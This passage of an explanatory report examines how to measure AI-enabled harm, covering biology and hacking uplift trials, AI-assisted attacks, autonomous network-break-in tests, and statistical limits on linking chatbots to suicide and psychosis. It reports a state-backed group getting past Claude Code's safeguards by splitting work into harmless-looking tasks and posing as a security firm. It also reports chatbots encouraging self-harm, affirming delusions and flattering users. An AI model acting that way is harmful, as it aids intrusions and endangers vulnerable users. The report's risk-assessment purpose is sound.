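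### Different kinds of help

AI might let someone carry out an attack that they otherwise could not. It might make an attack cheaper, faster or more likely to succeed. It might also make attacks more frequent, because more people try or each attacker tries more often.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) breaks risk into the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm from each success. Multiplying the first three gives the expected number of successful attacks. In this invented example, AI changes only the number of attackers and how often they attack.

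| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 10 | 20 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 2% |
| Successful attacks each year | 200 | 600 |

The number of successful attacks triples, although no single attempt is more likely to work. An experiment that gave each volunteer one attempt and counted the successes would find no uplift.

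The kind of help that matters most depends on the attack. Fraud is already common, so AI could do a lot of damage by making it cheaper and more frequent. With an engineered virus, the main worry is that AI could help someone succeed who would otherwise fail, because one success might be enough for a catastrophe.

### How an uplift trial works

Like the persuasion experiments, an uplift trial assigns participants to groups at random. Half get AI and the internet, and the rest get only the internet. Everyone has the same task and the same amount of time. Ideally, the people who score the results do not know who had AI.

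In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 16 researchers who had worked on such trials described what can go wrong. The volunteers are usually students or professionals, whose motives differ from those of criminals. A trial also has to pick one route to an attack, and finding no uplift on that route does not rule it out on others. People in the comparison group can cheat by using a chatbot at home, whereas patients in a drug trial would find it hard to get the experimental drug. The AI can also change during the study. One team found that a model refused more requests after an update.

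The measured effect also depends on what a model is compared with. In a small trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection tested whether its Beam model helped novices plan a dangerous biological project more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. This comparison helps determine whether releasing Beam would add to the danger, but it does not measure how much more either model helps than an internet search. If every new model only has to be about as safe as the last one, many small increases in danger could add up without any trial finding a large one. The technical report concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but a small, statistically inconclusive comparison cannot support that claim.

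Most trials have been small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies of how much AI helps people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They include a 2024 exercise with 15 teams that found no significant uplift, and two laboratory studies, one with eight people and one with ten.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

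The largest laboratory trial took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research group Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions and no instructions beyond the goals and safety rules.

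Active Site gave 77 participants the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, and gave the other 76 only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, more than doubled it or made no difference.

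Some results suggested that AI helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI group's opinion of the models fell during the study.

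Novices do much better with AI on tasks they can do entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on written questions and programming problems, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. How well someone answers biology questions is evidently a poor guide to how well they will perform in a laboratory.

### Why the null result is weak evidence of safety

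Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had little chance of detecting even a substantial effect. Five people in the internet group succeeded, so 13 in the AI group would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant. If AI had doubled the number of successes to ten, the published result would still have been "no significant difference".

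A trial of this size is even worse at detecting rare successes. Suppose AI enabled one novice in 1,000 to complete a dangerous project that none could complete without it. There would be about a 93% chance that none of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded. But if 10,000 novices attempted the project with AI, about ten could complete it.

The trial is evidence against a very large average effect. If AI had made novices five times as likely to finish, about 25 of the 77 should have succeeded, but four did. The result applies only to the novices and tasks in the trial and to the models of mid-2025.

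The weak result had two common explanations. Laboratory work may need tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, or the models may not yet have been good enough. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes an analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND that supports the second explanation for at least one task. To succeed, participants had to choose the right materials on a computer before doing the laboratory work. The original records counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 finished the task, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle.

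Many of the 56 had requested several materials, including wrong ones. According to their laboratory notebooks, only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. The 12 successes are 41% of that group, compared with 21% of all 56. The 41% may overstate how easy the practical work was, since people who planned correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But the analysis shows that bad planning stopped many people before their practical skill mattered, and that the AI had often given them incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

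### A hacking trial that soon went out of date

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports another large trial, which RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. RAND gave 157 people practice hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

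On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Nearly everyone failed the harder challenges, with or without AI. Most of the measured effects were not statistically significant. If half of the participants were novices, the margin of error for the effect on novices would be roughly 20 points, so the true effect on their completion rate for the easiest challenge could have been anywhere from about zero to almost 40 points.

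AI seemed to help novices most at the beginning, perhaps by giving them enough knowledge or confidence to continue. This could lead more people to attempt an attack, even if few complete it. The models' safety training also limited their help, as half of the people with AI had at least one request refused.

By the time RAND published these results in May 2026, they no longer described the best available AI. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to models available in April, using Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude run programs and carry out long tasks. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person had to step in only when a program got stuck. People in the original trial had eight hours and almost never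 solved the harder challenges.

The second study was not a randomised trial, but chance is unlikely to explain the change. Novices working without AI had failed the harder challenges, where success had been very rare, but someone with no hacking skill could now get an AI agent to complete them. Many real targets are better protected than these practice challenges, which have no staff watching for intruders.

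### A spying campaign and a bombing

Trials measure how much AI helps people with artificial tasks. After a real attack, investigators can sometimes prove that the attacker used AI, but this doesn't prove that AI changed the outcome.

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to spy on companies and government agencies. The group targeted about 30 and broke into a few. It tricked Claude by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of important decisions. Claude made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret.

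There is strong evidence that the group used AI, because the attack ran through Anthropic's systems. How much AI helped is much less certain. State-backed groups broke into similar organisations long before chatbots existed, so AI probably did not make the campaign possible. AI's 80 to 90% share of the work also does not measure how much more the attackers achieved. If staff time had been the only limit, the same staff, doing 10 to 20% of the work on each operation, could have run five to ten times as many. If the limit was finding valuable targets or making sense of stolen files, AI might mainly have saved the group money on staff.

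In the physical attack, on 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army Special Forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which injured seven people. Six days later, police announced that he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

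Here too, Livelsberger is known to have used AI, but it probably made little difference to whether the attack happened. He had long military experience, and if OpenAI's account is right, he could have found the same information with a search engine. ChatGPT may have saved him time or made him more confident. Investigators could measure how hard the information was to find without AI by asking people with similar experience to look for it, but that would not show whether Livelsberger would have kept looking.

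Anthropic also scored people who had used its models for hacking by how much risk their activity posed. It rated 33% of them medium risk or higher in the first half of the study period and 56% in the second. The increase could mean that AI was helping attackers do more sophisticated work. But the company counted only people it had caught, so the increase might partly reflect better detection of serious attackers. Even an accurate score would not show what these people could have done without Claude.

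### Evidence that investigators may never get

Both cases left unusually good records. In many others, the attacker may delete the conversations or use an account under a false name, and the company may no longer have a copy when the police ask for one. A missing log is not evidence that the attacker didn't use AI. If investigators count only cases with surviving logs, they will underestimate how often attackers use it.

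Attackers can also combine several tools. One might use a search engine to choose a target, one chatbot to write a convincing email, another to write code, and a hacking program older than both chatbots. The company behind each tool would see only a small, possibly innocent-looking part of the attack. Removing any one tool might make no difference, because the attacker could replace it. In one test by Sperisen and colleagues, an AI model used progress that a different model had already made in breaking into a system. They say this would make real attacks harder to attribute.

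Delay makes these gaps worse. Suppose someone spends several months learning laboratory skills with a chatbot's help in 2026 and uses them in an attack in 2029. The chatbot conversations might include nothing about an attack, only three-year-old questions that any biology student might ask. By then the attacker might also have taken courses, read textbooks and switched chatbots several times. Shorter delays can cause problems too, since an intruder who steals a password in March may not use it until October.

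The largest gap in the records comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Their developers do not see the conversations and cannot ban users, and people can retrain the models to remove their safety restrictions. Usage data from OpenAI or Anthropic therefore leaves out attackers who switch to these models, perhaps after being refused or banned. Nobody can calculate a rate of misuse for open-weight models either, because the number of downloads does not show how many people use a model or for what. If attackers moved to open-weight models, AI companies could detect fewer attacks even as AI-assisted attacks increased.

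Open-weight models are only slightly less capable than the best closed ones. In its 2025 evaluations, AISI found that they trailed by six to ten months on hacking tasks. In later tests reported by The Decoder, AISI found a lag of about four months on some measures and seven months on a simulated attack on a company network. A long test run of the network attack cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

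### Capability and observed harm

AISI builds simulated company networks to see whether AI can break into them unaided. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack called The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network was small and weakly defended.

Eight months later, AISI had results from a much harder network, Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

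The model's 12 successes in a row are strong evidence of capability, meaning what a system can do under test conditions. If its true success rate on this network were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. But all 12 runs used the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed elsewhere.

The tests measured capability, not harm, and hurt nobody. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block hacking requests. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. To cause harm with the same capability, an attacker would have to get a model to cooperate, choose a real target, get past its defenders, and steal or damage something.

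Stopping most attacks may not be enough if attempts are cheap. If real defences stopped 99% of attempts, each attempt cost $50 and attackers could keep trying new targets, each success would cost them $5,000 on average. Open-weight models also make GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards less reassuring. If these models took four to seven months to match it, attackers could gain a similar capability without the safeguards between April and July 2027. These dates are only illustrative, because AISI warned that its earlier estimates of the lag did not predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps in capability.

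OpenAI's threshold for "Critical", its highest category of hacking risk, is also based on capability. A model reaches it if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI said it could not rule out this level of capability for its then-forthcoming Astra model. A company can apply such a threshold before anyone is harmed, but a model can pass it without having been used in a real attack.

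### The case for bottlenecks and the case against waiting

People who think the danger is often exaggerated point out that attackers need more than information. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that AI mainly gives lone attackers information and help with solving problems, while their lack of expertise and the physical work still hold them back. A ransomware gang likewise has to negotiate with its victims and launder the money. If AI can't help with the hardest step, better advice may lead to few additional attacks.

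AI can multiply the number of successful attacks even when a bottleneck limits the total. Suppose 20% of would-be attackers can produce a workable plan and 5% of those can carry it out, so 1% succeed overall. If AI raises the first figure to 80%, the overall rate quadruples to 4%. The bottleneck may also be weaker for some groups. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that organised groups can share skills and equipment, and that even a modest improvement could matter a great deal for a state that already has specialists.

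Others doubt that the bottleneck is strong enough to rely on. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills. The laboratory trial partly supports both positions. Few novices finished the tasks, but many failed because of bad advice that newer models are less likely to give. The bottleneck argument has become much weaker for hacking, because AI can now carry out many of the steps itself.

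The strength of the bottleneck also affects how much a trial result should change estimates of real danger. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. They evidently thought other obstacles would offset much of the uplift.

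Waiting to see whether outbreaks doubled would be a very poor test. Suppose that, without AI, a human-caused outbreak happened on average once every 50 years. The chance of a decade without one would be 82%. If AI doubled the rate, the chance would still be 67%, so ten years without an outbreak would be only slight evidence that AI was safe. NASA's record of successful flights was weak evidence for the same reason, although each flight risked only a few lives. And if an outbreak did happen, investigators might still be unable to tell whether AI had contributed to it.

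That is a good reason to act on capability tests for the most severe attacks, but it does not settle how much to restrict AI. Defenders use the same models to find and fix weaknesses, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone omit this benefit. Some precautions are useful whoever is right. For example, a hospital that can restore its records from a backup is better protected whether or not the attacker used AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy results.

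## Health records, surveys and national statistics

American death certificates record suicides whether or not anyone suspects a chatbot played a part, so the national total includes deaths that newspapers, lawyers and AI companies never hear about. But the total doesn't show who used a chatbot, and a product could cause hundreds of deaths a year without visibly changing it.

### What the suicide total could hide

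In 2024, 48,824 Americans died by suicide. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, give a provisional count of 48,789 for 2025. Such totals would vary from year to year even if the underlying risk stayed the same, just as 100 coin tosses do not always produce 50 heads. If the deaths are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the count, which measures this chance variation, is roughly the square root of the expected number. With 49,000 expected deaths:

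$$\sqrt{49{,}000} \approx 221 \qquad 2 \times 221 = 442 \approx 0.9\%\ \text{of}\ 49{,}000$$

The count will fall within two standard deviations of the expected number in about 95% of years. A rise of fewer than about 440 deaths is therefore hard to distinguish from chance, although 440 is about 30 times the number of people who died in the two shuttle accidents.

Suppose that chatbot users account for a quarter of the suicides that would happen without chatbots, and that chatbots affect only the people who use them. A 0.9% rise in the total would then mean a relative risk among users of

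$$1 + \frac{0.009}{0.25} = 1.036$$

A product could raise its users' risk of suicide by 3.6%, causing about 440 deaths a year, without a clear change in the national number of suicides. It would account for about 3.5% of suicides among its users, so no family could prove from the statistics alone that the product caused a relative's death. This calculation is hypothetical and is not evidence that chatbots are causing such deaths.

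The quarter is a guess. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a survey in which 52% of Americans used chatbots weekly, while *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10.3% of adults used generative AI every day. Users' share of suicides is probably lower than their share of the population, because older men have a high suicide rate and probably use chatbots less than younger people. *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023* (Garnett and Zehner, 2025) gives a 2023 rate of 40.7 per 100,000 for men aged 75 and over, compared with 14.1 for the whole population.

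The threshold of 440 deaths is also too low in practice, because nobody knows exactly how many suicides to expect. Comparing one year with the year before raises it to about 630, since both counts vary by chance. Real changes in the risk can be much larger than this chance variation. CNN's *Suicide deaths reached a record high in the US in 2022* (2023) reported that the suicide rate had risen by 10% in two years, almost entirely before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. After such a rise, analysts could easily detect a further 5% increase in one year, or about 2,450 deaths, but would struggle to attribute it to chatbots.

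| Users' share of suicides without chatbots | Relative risk that would raise the total by 0.9% | Relative risk that would raise it by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.09 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 1.036 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.018 | 1.1 |

Late reports add to the uncertainty. In the May 2026 data that Ahmad and colleagues used, the 2025 count was 35 below the 2024 count. By September it was nearly 250 above, according to KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026). The revision was larger than one standard deviation.

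The total is still good evidence against a very large harm. If chatbots had doubled the risk among users who accounted for a quarter of suicides, they would have added about 12,000 deaths a year and raised the total by 25%. Instead, the total remains slightly below the 2022 peak of 49,476 reported in KFF's *Suicide Deaths*.

### Looking at younger people

Analysts could look only at young people, more of whom use chatbots, but a smaller group's death count varies proportionally more by chance. In a group with 5,000 suicides a year, two standard deviations come to 141 deaths, or 2.8%. Even if chatbot users accounted for half of those deaths, their relative risk would have to reach about 1.057 for the rise to stand out, compared with 1.036 for the whole country.

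Suicide rates among young people have also changed a great deal for other reasons. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reports in *Notes from the Field* that the rate among people aged 10 to 24 rose by 62% between 2007 and 2021 and has since fallen.

Emergency departments see many more suicide attempts than there are suicide deaths, and most departments that share data with the CDC do so within a day. *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, by Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, reports an average of 13,889 such visits a month in 2025 at the 3,184 facilities with consistent records. Chance variation in a yearly total at that rate is only about 0.5%, again using two standard deviations.

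Among 12- to 17-year-olds, suspected suicide attempts fell from 99.6 per 10,000 emergency visits in 2021 to 73.3 in 2024, then rose to 78.9 in 2025. The fall happened while ChatGPT was spreading, but these figures alone don't show whether chatbots increased or reduced suicide attempts. Singichetti and colleagues suggest that attempts may have fallen because teenagers felt less cut off from other people as the pandemic receded.

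The share of this age group's emergency visits that were for suspected attempts rose in 2025, mostly because emergency visits for all reasons fell by 5.1%. The monthly number of visits for suspected attempts rose by 2.2%, from 3,225 to 3,295.

### The Danish psychiatric records

Health records can show that a patient used a chatbot, if someone wrote it down. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues at Aarhus University looked for such notes in the records of nearly 54,000 patients. The OECD's monitor listed their paper, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients with mental illness*, as a single incident.

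*AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes how researchers searched more than ten million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested. They found 181 notes about 126 patients, all of whom had used the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. Two researchers read each note separately and discussed the cases they disagreed on.

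The researchers judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or for company, and 20 used them for practical tasks.

Any rate of harm calculated from these numbers depends almost entirely on the denominator. Dividing 38 by all 54,000 patients gives 0.07%, which would be the rate of harm only if every patient had used a chatbot and staff had recorded every harm. Dividing by the 126 patients whose notes mention a chatbot gives 30%, which would be right only if those patients were typical chatbot users. Staff are probably more likely to write about a chatbot when it worries them.

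The number of patients who used chatbots is unknown, but it must have been much larger than 126, which is 0.23% of the patients. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys, mostly of the general public or of chatbot users, in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used chatbots for their mental health. If 5% of the Danish patients had used one for any purpose, there would have been about 2,700 users.

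The Danish staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and patients may not volunteer that they use them. In RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), most of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice said they had told nobody. Østergaard calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg, and the notes probably do omit many other such cases, but they also omit people whom chatbots helped or did not affect.

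Notes about potentially harmful chatbot use became more common over the period. Aarhus University's *New research* quotes Østergaard as saying that part of the increase probably came from staff becoming more aware of chatbots. NASA's count of foam losses had a similar weakness, because it depended on which flights had cameras that could record them.

The researchers acknowledge that the notes cannshow what would have happened to the 38 patients without chatbots. These people were already receiving psychiatric care, and some would have had delusions anyway. When Moslemzadeh and colleagues studied rofecoxib in old British medical records, they could use prescriptions to work out when each patient had taken the drug. Doctors don't prescribe ChatGPT, so health records rarely show when a patient started using it or how much.

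Østergaard says that enough is known to urge caution for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This advice is reasonable even though the study could not measure how much chatbots raise the risk, because a psychiatrist can easily ask patients about chatbot use, and a delusion that a chatbot validates could be dangerous.

### Psychosis risk and heavy use

Surveys can ask people about chatbots even if they have never seen a psychiatrist. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) recruited 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 through a website for paid research volunteers in July 2025. A 21-item questionnaire measured possible early symptoms of psychosis and the distress they caused. A high score means someone should have a proper assessment, but it is not a diagnosis.

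After exclusions, 846 of the participants had used generative AI, and 241 of these scored above the cutoff for elevated risk.

| | Elevated risk | Low risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% | 2.56 |
| Usually used it for more than 30 minutes at a time | 13.3% | 10.4% | 1.32 |
| Saw AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% | 3.08 |
| Said AI gave them facts about how others were working to harm them | 17.0% | 3.1% | 6.32 |

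The odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other. In the first row, the odds of using AI several times a day were 53 to 188 in the elevated-risk group and 60 to 544 in the low-risk group, which gives an odds ratio of 2.56. The difference in session length could easily be due to chance, although the study's abstract lists it among the significant results.

Heavy chatbot use might cause symptoms of psychosis, or people who already have symptoms might use chatbots more (reverse causation), as some of the published cases suggest. A one-time survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, as Buck and Maheux acknowledge. They also found that people who had never used AI had about the same average symptom score as those who had, which is weak evidence against a large effect from merely trying a chatbot.

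Some of the association may arise because the questions overlap. Someone who thinks that people are plotting against them will score highly on the psychosis questionnaire and may also say that AI has revealed the plot, so the survey partly measures the same belief twice. Other statements are poor signs of illness. For example, 14.7% of the low-risk group agreed that AI systems are at their core an attempt by powerful people to control the world, a political opinion that many healthy people might hold.

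### Other causes of the same pattern

Perlis and colleagues surveyed 20,847 American adults and found that the odds of at least moderate depression were 30% higher among daily users of generative AI. This association could be due to confounding, where another factor makes both daily use and depression more likely without either causing the other.

In an invented example, 40% of daily AI users have recently lost a job, compared with 20% of everyone else. Depression affects 30% of people who have lost a job and 10% of those who have not, whether or not they use AI. Depression therefore affects 18% of daily users and 14% of everyone else, so the odds of depression are about 35% higher among daily users even though AI use caused none of it. Researchers can adjust for job loss if they ask about it, but they will not have asked about every factor that affects both AI use and depression.

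There are plausible confounders among young people too. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* reports a survey of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24, in which the heaviest users included those who had been bullied or had experienced violence at home. Both experiences can cause depression on their own.

People's reasons for using AI also seem to matter. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of young adults in which those who used AI for emotional support had more depression and anxiety, while those who used it for learning had less. The same chatbots could affect people differently depending on the conversation. But unhappy people are also more likely to ask for emotional support, and severely depressed people may not feel like learning anything.

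### What teenagers remember

Nagata and colleagues also review a survey of 3,466 American adolescents by Hinduja and Patchin (2026), in which 47.1% reported at least one harm from a chatbot. Some said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves (14.7%) or to have suicidal thoughts (13.0%), and younger adolescents reported these experiences more often.

If these answers are accurate, about one in seven adolescents has used a chatbot that encouraged self-harm. Such replies certainly occur. Nagata and colleagues describe a simulation in which 90% of the companion and support chatbots backed a depressed teenager's plan to withdraw from other people. The survey is much less reliable as a measure of how often such replies occur.

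Recall bias can arise because people who have become ill tend to search their memories for a cause. The mother of a baby with a malformation may remember every tablet she took during pregnancy, while the mother of a healthy baby has forgotten most of hers. Similarly, a teenager who later felt suicidal might remember a chatbot's ambiguous reply as encouragement, while one who stayed well might forget an identical reply. Comparing what they report would then show a link between the chatbot and suicidal feelings even if both had received the same messages.

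The survey may also have missed some harmful advice, because a teenager who trusted a chatbot might not regard the advice as encouragement. Others may have misunderstood the question or answered it as a joke, which would distort the results most for uncommon experiences. Researchers could check by asking some participants, with their families' permission, to share the conversations they had in mind.

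### Following the same people over time

A cohort study questions the same people more than once, so it can show which problem came first. Nagata and colleagues describe one by Huang and colleagues (2024), who measured anxiety, depression and dependence on AI among Chinese adolescents and tested whether each predicted later changes in the others. Adolescents who were more anxious or depressed at the start tended to become more dependent on AI later. Their use of AI to escape their feelings or for social contact partly explained this link. Dependence on AI did not predict worse mental health later.

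This study is some of the best evidence for reverse causation, but it does not prove that AI is harmless. It appeared in 2024, before OpenAI released the flattering versions of GPT-4o that worried its testers. It measured dependence, not what the chatbot said. Failing to find an effect also does not rule out a small one, or a severe one in a few people.

Chatbots may also contribute to later problems. In another cohort, Folk and Dunn (2025, cited by Buck and Maheux) report that turning to AI for companionship predicts increased loneliness four months later. The year-long survey of Character.AI users also linked chatbot companionship to lower well-being. These results are compatible with the Chinese study, since lonely people could turn to chatbots and then become lonelier.

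Even when chatbot use comes before a harm, it may not be the cause. Someone whose marriage is breaking down might start confiding in a chatbot in January and be lonelier in May because their partner has moved out. A cohort study can reduce this problem by asking about marriages, jobs and other events, but the studies so far have followed far too few people to detect rare outcomes such as a first psychosis.

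### Outages, withdrawals and new laws

Sometimes chatbot use changes for reasons unrelated to users' health. Researchers can then compare the people affected with similar people who were not, almost as if someone had assigned them at random. Economists call this a natural experiment.

Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries and found that the block increased the use of tools for getting around it. They studied work, not mental health, but health researchers studying such a ban would face the same problem. If people evade the ban, it will seem to have less effect than giving up chatbots would.

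An outage stops chatbot use abruptly, but it is usually far too short to show an effect on suicides. The United States has about 134 suicides a day, with a standard deviation of about 12, so only a fall of about 23 would stand out from normal variation. If users accounted for a quarter of suicides, or about 34 a day, a one-day outage would show a clear effect only if chatbots caused more than two-thirds of those deaths. A harm that takes months to develop would also not disappear in a day.

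Researchers have more time to study the effects of withdrawing a model when the withdrawal is permanent. Rowe and colleagues found surges of grief on Reddit after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which shows that its loss upset some users, but not whether they were healthier six months later. Someone who loses an AI companion could feel worse at first and then start seeing more friends, so a study that stopped after two weeks might reach the wrong conclusion. Researchers would also need OpenAI to identify who had used GPT-4o heavily, since hospitals do not have that information.

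New laws on AI companions cover whole states and take effect at different times. Mills Rodrigo reports that New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's at the start of 2026, and that Washington and Oregon passed similar laws in 2026. Researchers could use emergency-department data to compare changes in these states with changes elsewhere.

Suppose that suspected suicide attempts among teenagers fell from 80 to 74 per 10,000 emergency visits in a state that restricted chatbots, and from 80 to 77 in similar states that did not. The estimated effect of the restriction would be

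$$(74 - 80) - (77 - 80) = -3$$

The fall of three in the other states is used to estimate what would have happened in the first state without the chatbot law. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the states would have followed the same trend without the law. If the first state had also opened new youth clinics that year, the method would wrongly attribute the clinics' effect to the law.

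California's law may change too little for this kind of study. It requires chatbots to remind minors every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to an AI. OpenAI says fewer than 2% of teenagers used ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break, so most would never see a reminder. If the law had no measurable effect, that would be evidence about the reminders, not about whether chatbots are safe. A company might also introduce the same reminders nationwide, leaving no unaffected states for comparison.

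Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee have stricter laws that ban AI systems designed for mental-health treatment, but the bans do not cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT. If people switched from a treatment app to ChatGPT, a comparison between states would measure the effect of changing products. An age restriction that teenagers could not easily evade would be more informative, because researchers could compare people just below the age limit with people just above it, who are alike in most other ways.

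### Benefits that could offset harms

Chatbots may also prevent some suicides, and the evidence for this needs the same scrutiny. RAND found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) estimates this at about 8.2 million people and reports that 91.7% found the advice helpful.

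That approval is weak evidence of better health. AJMC notes that it may reflect the chatbots' tendency to affirm what users say, and users also liked the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw. People also tend to ask for help when they feel worst, and many would feel better the next day whatever they did, so they can credit a chatbot with an ordinary recovery. They can also blame a chatbot for an illness that began before they used it.

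The benefit also depends on what users would otherwise have done. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that four in ten teenagers with a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental-health services. A chatbot that suggests calling a crisis line could help someone who would have spoken to nobody. It could also keep a teenager from telling a parent who might have found better help. RAND's finding that most young users had told nobody fits both possibilities.

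The randomised trials that Sohn and colleagues combined are stronger evidence of benefit, but they tested chatbots designed for treatment, not the general-purpose ones most people use. The small fall in suicides between 2022 and 2024 is weak evidence that chatbots save lives, just as a small rise would be weak evidence that they kill people. KFF suggests that the national crisis line, wider access to health benefits and distance from the pandemic may have contributed to the fall.

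If chatbots cause some suicides and prevent others, the total number of suicides might not show either effect. If they caused 600 a year and prevented another 600, the total would not change, although 1,200 people would have lived or died because of a chatbot. If they caused 600 and prevented 900, the total would fall by 300, too small a change to distinguish from chance.

Totals have hidden opposing trends among different groups. The national suicide rate was almost the same in 2023 as in 2018, but between 2022 and 2023 the rate rose among women aged 75 and over and fell among men of the same age. In the emergency-department data, between 2021 and 2025, the share of visits for suspected suicide attempts fell by 20.8% among 12- to 17-year-olds and rose by 15.2% among people aged 55 to 64.

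Breaking the figures down by age would reveal offsetting effects only if chatbots mainly helped one age group and harmed another. A chatbot might instead help one 16-year-old ask for treatment and persuade another to refuse it. To separate those effects, researchers would need to know what each teenager discussed with the chatbot and what happened to them afterwards. Finding the harm would be useful even if the two effects cancelled out, because a company might be able to change how its chatbot responds to a delusion without losing the conversations that lead people to get help.

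## What monitoring of deployed AI would need

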